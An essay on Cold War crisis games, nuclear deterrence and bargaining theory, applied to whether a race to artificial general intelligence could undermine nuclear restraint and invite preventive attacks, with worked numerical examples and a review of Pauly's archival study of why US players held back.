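# Mutual Vulnerability and Restraint in Cold War Crisis Games and AGI Races

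## Mutual vulnerability, crisis games and the idea of a decisive AI lead

Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can inflict unacceptable damage on the other, even if the other strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable for much of the Cold War because each had nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack. In the same period, American officials, military officers and scholars rehearsed crises in games where teams played the governments, and the teams rarely used nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation is a common explanation, but Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, also found other motives in the records of the games.

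Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that explanation newly important. Some strategists expect that the first state to build AI far beyond its rivals' could dominate them permanently, regardless of their arsenals. If so, or if governments merely believe it, the caution of the Cold War players may be a poor guide to how leaders would behave in an AI race. The old idea of attacking a rival before it grows too strong might also become appealing again.

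### Second-strike forces

Mutual vulnerability requires each side, however large its arsenal, to have nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. Strategists call these weapons, together with the surviving means to command them, a second-strike force. This force gives a state assured retaliation, the near-certainty that it can strike back with devastating force after being struck first. To escape that retaliation, an enemy would need a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys or disables the state's nuclear force before the state can use it.

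*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of the difference. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, was arguing against a widespread view that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made war nearly impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack of that size. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past an alert air defence. Having more weapons would not help much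 either, since one outmoded atomic bomb on the right target might destroy many modern aircraft and missiles.

In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Communication is easy to overlook, but even an undamaged bomber is no deterrent if orders can't reach it. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* treats the control system as a part of the deterrent that must itself survive an attack. Wohlstetter thought the balance was precarious and that a state had to keep working and spending to stay able to retaliate.

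For a state that does manage it, relative size matters much less. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as his example in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter not only because of their explosive power but also because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. He compares earlier wars between great powers to a wrestling match, in which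 the stronger side could throw the weaker, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the sides bid in risk. The side that cares more about the stakes may outbid the one with the bigger army. War remains possible, and the danger grows with how much both sides care.

### How a crisis game ran

A crisis game, often called a political-military game, is an exercise in which teams play governments in an invented crisis while a control team decides the results. RAND's Social Science Division played its Cold War Game in the mid-1950s, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Pentagon later ran their own versions. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) wrote that, unlike in a traditional war game, human judgment matters more than material strength in a crisis game and nobody wins. RAND's designers first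 tried to give political and economic factors numerical values, but they dropped the attempt because it oversimplified the real world.

Lincoln Bloomfield directed the MIT games, and *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) reports on the second, POLEX II, which took three and a half days in September 1960. Two teams of seven played the American and Soviet governments, each with a chairman, a military adviser and a rapporteur. The scenario was a revolt against a pro-Western regime in a poor country. The teams wrote down their aims and their estimate of the situation, then made moves in four periods without meeting each other. They sent typed messages to a control group of two umpires and five consultants, which judged whether the moves were plausible, invented the rest of the world's reactions, and gave the teams a new situation. On the fourth morning everyone met to discuss what had happened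 and why.

The umpires could also push teams toward conflict. Both teams in POLEX II kept avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study, so between the third and fourth moves the umpires advanced the clock by thirty days and showed each side that its position would erode unacceptably unless it seriously considered sending in forces. The game ended with hostilities. The outcome of such a game therefore depends partly on the umpires, and a single outcome is weak evidence of what real governments would have done.

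The Pentagon's games had the same basic design and sometimes far more powerful players. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public event about the Sigma games on Southeast Asia, lists among the participants the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the CIA director John McCone, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the first Sigma game of 1964, one team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third China. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists about fifteen players per team and two moves over four days. Other games used lower-ranking players. The agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes the players in the July 1965 game as lieutenant colonels to major generals, with civilians of similar standing,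 and adds that senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year.

These games are useful to historians because of the discussion at the end. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, for example, contains a transcript of the senior players' critique. Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that such records preserve officials' own explanations of their choices, which scholars can rarely get for real crises.

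For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) surveyed the 148 people who had played in MIT's nine games, and 82 replied. About a third of the 148 were academics, and a quarter came from the Defense Department and the armed services. Nearly two thirds of those who described their involvement called it extreme or intense. Most said they had been neither more nor less willing to take risks than they would have expected, but 32 percent said more willing and only 12 percent less. If those answers are accurate, real officials are probably more cautious than a game suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because people were reporting on themselves, sometimes years later, and half of those who answered a question about unrealistic features named the way the control team had steered events.

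### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preventively when it strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and preemptively when it strikes because it believes the rival is about to attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what might have happened if the United States had possessed a fully working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders might have wanted to strike preventively, before the Soviet force became harder to destroy. Soviet leaders, expecting this, might have struck preemptively.

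Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in motive, so a disarming first strike can be either. Some writers on AI call any first strike "preemptive". Karl Mueller, a defence analyst who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the most relevant path to war in an AI race. A state might bomb, hack or sabotage a rival's data centres, or assassinate its researchers, because of what the rival could do in a few years. Mueller also notes that a preemptive war may be lawful, while a preventive one usually is not.

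A worried government could try to strike a deal instead, but a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. Political scientists call this obstacle to bargaining a commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the American case. Washington might pledge today never to use powerful AI to endanger another country's survival. Breaking the pledge would damage its reputation, but that could seem trivial to a government that AI had made overwhelmingly strong. The officials who made the pledge might also have left office by then, or changed their minds.

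### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Sources differ on the exact threshold. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Lawfare, refers to "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mueller requires that the AI be able to improve itself, because enthusiasts' forecasts of explosive growth and transformed militaries depend on that ability. Fearon uses the term for everything from current models to superintelligence, because people have claimed revolutionary military effects for all of them.

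A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest use much the same definition and point out that it implies the holder must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below an unacceptable level. A decisive advantage therefore requires both immunity from deterrence and permanence, and a state could have one without the other.

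A state that used AI to cut a rival's leaders off from their missiles might be immune to retaliation, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the link came back. A state can also have a lasting lead without being immune. The United States has been far ahead of North Korea economically and militarily for decades, with no sign of that ending, yet North Korean missiles still deter an invasion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said more generally in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically dominant state can force on weaker adversaries.

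Not every definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires it to be permanent. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state has one once it can disable all other nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could make a brief advantage last by disarming its rivals and then stopping them from rearming, but its government would have to choose to do that, and succeed. How long the advantage is likely to last also matters to rivals. Patell and Guest observe that a government which expects to catch up needs American restraint to hold only until then. A government has much more reason to gamble if it expects to be at another state's mercy forever.

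Governments will have to act before they know which of these forecasts is right. A decisive-advantage belief is a government's belief that the first state to reach advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not this is true. Mueller argues that such beliefs will affect stability more than the actual pace of AI progress will. These beliefs come in degrees, since a government might doubt that the advantage is possible, that its rival is on course to get it, or that the rival would use it to threaten other states' survival.

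### The argument under test

The worry about AI races rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Players in Cold War crisis games were cautious because the other side could retaliate.
2. A large enough lead in AI would remove the other side's ability to retaliate.
3. Caution would therefore fail in an AI race.

The opening premise is historical and may be only partly true. If players also held back for reasons unrelated to retaliation, some of their restraint could remain even if retaliation were no longer possible. The premise about AI is technical and disputed. Fearon thinks it is very unlikely, while AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes disarming strikes as a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

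Even if both premises are right, mutual vulnerability would disappear only at the end of the race, so the conclusion applies to a state that has already won and no longer fears retaliation. But the fear of preventive war is mostly about what the state that is behind might do before then, while both sides still have their arsenals. A government that bombed a rival's data centres at that stage would be attacking a country that could destroy its cities, much as it would have been in the Cold War.

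So the state that is behind would have to weigh the retaliation it could suffer now against a future helplessness that it only predicts. It might still attack. Patell and Guest think that governments could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their survival, and believing in the threat would be enough for this, even if the technology never delivered. But the state could also respond in other ways. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal what it can and put the technology to better use. A frightened government could also use its remaining time to strengthen its second-strike force with more decoys, more hidden weapons and command links that are harder to cut. Fearon believes that such measures can work, though he warns that the arms racing they bring would be costly and dangerous.

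## Theory: how retaliation restrains attack and how a coming power shift encourages it

Deterrence theory explains why a state that could strike first usually gains nothing by doing so, while bargaining theory explains why a state that is losing ground may fight anyway, even if it judges its chances realistically. In an AI race between nuclear powers, both would apply at once, with the threat of retaliation discouraging an attack and the coming power shift encouraging one.

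### Deterrence and the chance to reply

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a state deters an attack by convincing its enemy that attacking would do the enemy more harm than good. The state needs a force that can survive a first strike, and the enemy must believe the state would use it. That belief is hard to create, because a government whose cities have already been destroyed gains little by destroying the enemy's. A rational enemy might therefore expect it not to retaliate.

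The economist Alexander Field thinks no purely rational account of deterrence can overcome this difficulty. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field 2014) starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once. Field treats the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. He reasons that as long as an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate, a strong state should strike to finish the enemy off and a weak one should strike before it loses its own weapons. Since neither superpower attacked, he concludes that deterrence works because people are not wholly rational and self-interested.

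In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2018) doubts that von Neumann saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma. His more important objection is that nobody in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can retaliate, because the players choose without knowing each other's choice and then the game ends.

Zagare's own game gives the victim of an attack a turn to reply. In the usual ranking for a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 for attacking a passive rival and winning, 3 for peace, 2 for nuclear war and 1 for losing without a fight. The victim gets 1 if it does nothing and 2 if it retaliates, so it retaliates. The attacker then gets 2 instead of the 4 it hoped for, and would have got 3 by staying at peace. Attacking is now a mistake, even though both players are rational and their preferences haven't changed.

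This result holds only if the victim is both willing and able to retaliate. If the victim would rather lose than join in mutual destruction, attacking is again the better choice. The same is true if a first strike can disarm the victim, because the victim then loses its turn to reply and the players are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling also worried that two states might fight when neither wanted to. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

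The political scientist Robert Powell has argued that no such spiral occurs between rational adversaries. Fearon cites this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, his 1995 article on why states fail to reach bargains that would avoid war. Fearon himself thinks that if each side really prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, the two should be able to sort things out by talking.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, and repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed. In his model of war between states, where the disputed prize is worth 1, no peaceful settlement can enforce itself if the advantage of going first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. That advantage is a state's chance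 of winning when it attacks minus its chance when it waits. If attacking first raises the chance of victory from 40 to 80 percent, the advantage is 0.4, so two states whose costs add up to 0.3 could not keep any bargain, while two whose costs add up to 0.5 could.

A difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, and a nuclear war could do each side damage worth many times what they were fighting over. Fearon's condition can therefore hold only if an attacker expects to escape most of the damage, which assured retaliation rules out.

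Fearon doubts that even the leaders of July 1914, who had extreme views about the value of striking first, thought that first-strike advantages made war unavoidable. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. In his later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he similarly considers a premeditated first strike unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed, and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis.

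The fear need not be well founded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

### The commitment problem

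Fearon's account of preventive war needs no surprise and no misjudgment. Two states divide something valuable, such as territory, over many periods. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its higher chance from the next period onward. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states give to the next period's gains relative to this one's. The declining state attacks at once if

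δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The declining state attacks, roughly, if its coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that holding the whole prize forever is worth 10, the cost of war is 0.5, and the two states are evenly matched today. If the rising state's chance of winning will rise only to 55 percent, the declining state gets 4.5 by fighting now and can get 4.6 from peace, so it has no reason to attack. If the chance will rise to 90 percent, fighting still brings 4.5, but peace brings at most 1.45, even if the rising state gives up the entire prize for the one period in which it is still weak. Only a promise to concede more later could prevent the war, and that promise would not be credible.

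Both governments may agree exactly on who is stronger and by how much. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a future attack by its rival.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced preventive and preemptive war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Preemption fits this account, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in *The Armed Peace*, because a state that declines to strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Powell had already stated the general condition mathematically in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). The declining state must receive at least what it could win by fighting today, and the rising state will soon be able to insist on at least what it could win by fighting tomorrow. If the two claims add up to more than there is to divide,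 no peaceful division can satisfy both. Speed matters because a slow shift leaves time to adjust the bargain gradually. On this theory, forecasts that AI will soon improve itself within months are therefore more dangerous than forecasts of the same progress over decades.

Powell's 2006 article describes a separate motive for fighting, which is that deterring a rival forever may cost more than a single attempt to remove the threat. A government might be tempted to attack for this reason if it had to keep spending on decoys and hidden missiles to protect its arsenal from a rival's AI.

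Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war in Fearon's model. If the cost in the example rises from 0.5 to 20, twice the value of holding the whole prize forever, fighting now yields minus 15. The worst possible peace, in which the rising state takes everything from the second period on, still yields 1. (Fearon's inequality no longer applies at this cost, because it implies a demand larger than the whole prize.) So when the quarrel is over territory or influence, no shift in power makes a nuclear war worthwhile. This reasoning fails for a government that believes its rival will gain a decisive advantage, because it expects peace to end in the permanent loss of its independence, which would also be a catastrophe.

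Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, the rising state could not raise its demands, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now. A second-strike force partly solves this problem, so a rival's economic growth alone should not provoke a preventive war between nuclear powers. The rival would have to be gaining, or appear to be gaining, the ability to avoid retaliation.

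### A worked example

The choice can be written as a single inequality. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. A state attacks if

s·q·D > C + r·L

Here q is the chance that the rival gains dominance and uses it, D the loss if it does, and s the chance that attacking prevents this. C is the ordinary loss from attacking, r the chance of nuclear retaliation, and L the loss from that retaliation. Suppose D and L are both 1,000, C is 20 and s is 0.5.

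| Situation | q | r | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance looks unlikely | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25 | 120 | Wait |
| Dominance looks likely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 250 | 120 | Attack |
| Dominance looks likely, retaliation more probable | 0.5 | 0.3 | 250 | 320 | Wait |

The first and second rows differ only in the government's belief about its rival. With r at 0.1, the turning point is q = 0.24. That is higher than it may look, because q is the combined probability that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival will get it and that the rival will use it. A government that gave each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have a q of about 0.22 and would wait.

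If retaliation were certain, an attacker would lose 1,020, more than the 1,000 that even a perfect attack could save. But a state considering an attack on data centres would probably put r well below 1, because its rival might well respond with conventional weapons, sanctions or sabotage instead.

The example also assumes that a successful attack ends the danger, which is optimistic. Leventoğlu and Slantchev complain that the standard theory of preventive war never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. Bombing a data centre leaves an angry rival that can rebuild. Suppose that q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, as in the second row, but that after a successful attack the same threat has an 80 percent chance of returning. The attack then saves 50 instead of 250, and waiting is much better. To justify an attack that only delays the threat, the government would need at least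 a 48 percent chance of using the delay to escape the danger for good, perhaps by catching up, making its arsenal harder to destroy or reaching an agreement.

Attacking again whenever the rival recovers would not make attacking worthwhile. Three attacks at the same odds would carry a 27 percent chance of at least one nuclear retaliation and an expected loss of about 331, more than the 250 that permanent success was worth.

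The inequality leaves out the possibility that waiting also carries nuclear risk, because the rival might strike first. In that case, r should count only the extra risk that attacking creates. The inequality also leaves out bargaining. A rival that wanted to avoid an attack could try to lower q by accepting inspections, or lower D by sharing the benefits of its AI.

### The leader and the laggard

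Before the lead becomes decisive, the trailing state has the stronger motive to attack, because it stands to lose its independence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this motive. Under MAIM, each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. Early on, however, the leader's project may be easier to cripple, but it is hard for the trailing state to be sure that the project is a threat. By the time the threat is clear, the leader may have hidden its work, spread it out or nearly finished.

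The leader has less to gain from war at this stage because it expects to win if the race continues. It might still attack if the laggard were catching up, or strike preemptively if it thought the laggard was about to attack. It might also hurry to shorten the period in which it is exposed, but a hurrying leader looks much like one seeking dominance.

The laggard's position is most dangerous just before its rival's lead becomes decisive. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon may feel it has to strike first.

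Once the lead is decisive, the motives reverse. Attacking the leader's AI project no longer helps the laggard, so s is close to zero. The leader now has little to fear from retaliation, and Mueller notes that a state which had developed AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. With r at zero and the other numbers unchanged, a 5 percent chance that the rival would catch up and become dominant would justify an attack, since 25 exceeds the remaining cost of 20. But the leader might not need to fight, because it could order its rivals to shut down their AI projects and they would have little choice.

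### The stability–instability paradox

Mutual vulnerability makes a deliberate nuclear war less likely, but it may make smaller conflicts more likely. If both governments are confident that neither would risk its own cities over a limited clash, each can start such a clash more safely. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox and usually credit it to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who described it in the 1960s.

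This matters for AI because a laggard has options between bombing and doing nothing. Suppose that q is 0.1. On the earlier numbers, bombing the leader's data centres would prevent an expected loss of 50 but cause one of 120. A covert cyberattack might have only a 20 percent chance of success, but it might also cause an ordinary loss of only 5 and carry a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. It would prevent an expected loss of 20 and cause one of 15, so a government that would not bomb its rival would still have a reason to sabotage it.

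That calculation depends on the 1 percent figure being accurate. In Fearon's auction in risk, the side that is losing a small fight can always bid higher by accepting more risk. He thinks AI might help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear opponent, but the stakes are much higher when both governments believe a project will settle which of them dominates the other. That belief makes sabotage attractive to the laggard and should also make the leader more willing to escalate in response.

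### RAND's models of the race

Two formal models from RAND apply game theory to the AGI race directly. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

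(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating then gains a country 16. If the shared danger is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is above 16, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

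Abraham and colleagues assume that second place is worth something, because the loser can still adopt the technology. A government that believes the winner gains a decisive advantage would disagree. If it valued second place at minus 200, it would gain 60 by accelerating, and even much greater dangers would no longer deter it.

Mutual racing is always stable because of another assumption, that one reckless country is enough to bring the full danger on both. Once a rival is racing, joining in adds no further risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. If one racing country created a danger of 20 and two created 40, joining a rival in the race would gain a country 16 but add 20 to the danger, so it would do better to hold back.

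Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar assumption about a race that is already under way and draws a bleaker conclusion. If a failed AGI would ruin both sides equally, whoever deployed it, the size of the disaster cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so making the disaster worse does not slow anyone down. Tan presents this as a challenge to the logic of mutually assured destruction, but a state can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, whereas in Tan's model it cannot avoid the disaster by not deploying. Tan also finds that a penalty that falls only on the country that deploys can slow the race, which is much closer to how retaliation works.

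Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. Suppose a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains 10 more than it loses from the added danger. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution has to be worth only about 1.1 more per round than racing to sustain cooperation. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be worth 10 more. Expecting AGI soon therefore encourages countries to race, even if their view of the prize hasn't changed.

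No country in this model can attack another, so the model cannot show whether mutual vulnerability would prevent a preventive war. A government may be unable to resist building a weapon but still hold back from using it. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, a state loses 1 by building nuclear weapons but can then take 2 from a rival that has none. Both states therefore build and end up worse off, but it doesn't follow that either would fire.

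*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes hostile acts. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. This result follows directly from Root's choice of a prisoner's dilemma. If sabotage were likely to fail or provoke a punishing response, the payoffs would be different and the result might be too.

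Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Wonder weapons make losing worse, much as a lower value for second place does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The finding on repeated play is more surprising, since the threat of later punishment usually helps players to cooperate. Fearon's gunslinger example suggests one way this can fail, because a victim eliminated by the first betrayal cannot punish it. Root finds that cooperation can return once the countries also face accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, although Tan's reasoning implies that such shared dangers would do little to restore cooperation once a race had begun.

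The result on preemptive strikes is the most relevant to mutual vulnerability, but it cannot hold for every set of payoffs. If a strike always brought devastating retaliation, and losing the race were less bad than that retaliation, neither country would ever strike, so adding the option to the game would change nothing. The option can make the race less stable only if striking first sometimes looks better than waiting, either because retaliation is uncertain or because losing the race seems about as bad as nuclear war.

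## Archival evidence: why US officials held back in games from 1958 to 1972

In theory, an enemy that can hit back makes attacking a mistake. To find out whether American officials held back for that reason when they rehearsed nuclear crises, the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972, which don't include RAND's games of the mid-1950s. Pauly found that players wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but also that they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Fear of retaliation was the most common reason, though it came up in fewer than half of the games.

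### The games and the players

Pauly was a graduate student at MIT when he came across the university's old games in its archive, and he then went on to search presidential archives. In an interview on the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast, he said he had looked at more than 26 games but kept only those he considered strong tests of why people refrain from nuclear use. Only some of the opponents in those games had nuclear weapons.

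A game can test restraint only if players are free to act without it. Organisers who wanted to study conventional war sometimes told players that nuclear weapons were off limits. Players who knew which round was the last could also use nuclear weapons in that round without facing the consequences. Thomas Schelling, who designed games with Lincoln Bloomfield at MIT before the Pentagon asked him to run its own, objected to banning nuclear weapons and to revealing the last round. He and Bloomfield left the nuclear option open and did not tell players when the game would end.

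Pauly calls the players "strategic elites", meaning people like those who would advise a president on nuclear weapons. His best evidence comes from stenographers' transcripts of the discussions after the games, but these don't name the speakers. Pauly often knows who was in the room, but he can't tell from the transcripts whether the reluctance came mainly from generals or from civilians, or whether a few regular players voiced it repeatedly.

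A team's decision could also be one person's. In the file of an MIT game, Pauly found a research assistant's note about Walt Rostow, later Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. The assistant wrote that it would be no exaggeration to say that Rostow was the Blue team, the usual name for the American side. He had dominated the discussion so completely that hardly anyone else could speak. Without the note, a historian would have taken Rostow's views for the group's judgment, and one person may have dominated other games without anyone recording it.

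### Five kinds of talk

Pauly adapted his method from Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who argues that a moral taboo helps explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Tannenwald looked for "taboo talk" among decision makers, while Pauly looked for five kinds of talk, one for each explanation he wanted to test. Ludvik gives the results in his review of the article.

| Explanation | What players worried about or believed | Games |
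|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy would retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons had no military use in the situation | 9 |
| Reputation | They or their country would look like warmongers | 8 |
| Ethics | Using nuclear weapons would be wrong | 2 or 3 |
| Precedent | Others would find it easier to use them later | 1 |

Ludvik gives the figure for ethics as three in his results but two in his conclusions, so the exact number is uncertain, though low either way.

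Pauly could record more than one reason for each game. Deterrence was the only reason recorded for five games, and practicality was the only reason recorded for one, SIGMA I-64. Reputation, ethics and precedent were never the only reason.

These totals also imply that at least seven of the 26 games had no reason that Pauly could place in one of his categories. The table contains 32 or 33 entries, and six of them belong to the six games with a single reason. Every other game with a recorded reason had at least two, so the remaining 26 or 27 entries can cover at most 13 games, for a total of 19. Even if the other seven include the two games in which players used nuclear weapons, players in at least five games held back without clearly explaining why.

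It is hard to know why these teams did not mention retaliation. A team facing the Soviet Union might have taken it for granted, while a team whose crisis never came near nuclear war might have had no nuclear restraint to explain.

Deterrence is also a broad category. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, complain that research on nuclear restraint lumps together two different thoughts, that retaliation would be terrible and that it would be likely. They agree that the two often go together, and cite Robert Powell's argument that as the costs of war rise, a smaller risk of escalation is enough to induce restraint. A count of 12 games can't show which thought held players back, and the difference could matter in an AI race. An AI lead that disabled most of a rival's missiles might make retaliation unlikely while leaving a small chance of losing several cities. Players who had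 mainly feared the damage might still hold back, while those who had held back mainly because retaliation seemed likely might not.

### EPSILON 72 and DETEX

Ludvik quotes a passage from EPSILON 72 that gives at least three reasons for restraint. The speaker said that nobody on the team, military or civilian, had seen any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. The team also doubted that political leaders would be willing to use them even in a larger war. Nobody would assure the players that the conflict would not escalate or, if it did, that the United States would achieve any worthwhile political aim. The speaker admitted that they had "waltzed around this question".

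Pauly classed the passage as deterrence. Ludvik accepts that reading, since the players did fear escalation, but thinks Pauly should have counted practicality as well. Even the worry about escalation was partly practical, because the players doubted that a bigger war would achieve anything, regardless of the harm it might do.

DETEX is better evidence of what happens when the risk is low. The game was part of an MIT series of exercises on naval weapons systems in crises, which Bloomfield wrote up in *DETEX* (1965). According to a participant's account in Pauly's appendix, the organisers designed the game to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as possible. Yet the American players never saw how nuclear bombing could deter further attacks. Pauly considered the passage ambiguous, while Ludvik finds it plausible that the players held back for practical reasons.

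Lowering the risk of retaliation did not tempt these players to use the weapons, because they could not see what the weapons would achieve. This suggests that fear of retaliation was not the only thing holding them back. The result is useful evidence for the AI question, but it comes from one game, and the organisers had reduced the danger without removing it. A team with a clearer military use for the weapons might have behaved differently.

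If Ludvik is right about both passages, and neither game is already counted under practicality, practicality's total rises from nine games to eleven, one fewer than deterrence. He finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's codings debatable, though not necessarily wrong, and says Pauly didn't explain well enough what counted as each kind of talk. The totals of 12, 9 and 8 are close enough that changing a quarter of the codings could reorder them. But ethics and precedent would still be rare unless nearly all the mistakes had undercounted them.

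### How the BETA games went nuclear

Players used nuclear weapons in only two games, and Pauly told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that these were the BETA series. They are almost certainly BETA I-67 and BETA II-67. The archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* describes them as two senior-level games that ran at the same time in the Pentagon from 20 April to 16 May 1967, with players from several agencies.

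In the game that Pauly recounts, the Soviet Union had seized West Berlin, and NATO had to decide whether to fight its way there across East Germany. The Blue team chose to fight, at first with conventional forces. When the enemy pinned down a couple of its divisions, Blue used tactical nuclear weapons to keep pushing up the autobahn. The Soviet Red team responded, and a limited nuclear war went on until Blue fired nuclear weapons from submarines in the Atlantic.

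Blue regarded those submarines as part of the same battle because they were meant to support it under the war plans. But long before the nuclear fighting began, Red had submitted a contingency plan to attack nuclear forces on US soil if Blue ever used nuclear weapons from outside the theatre of war. The control team decided that the submarine salvo met this condition and launched the attack on Red's behalf. Blue struck back, and the game ended in a global nuclear war.

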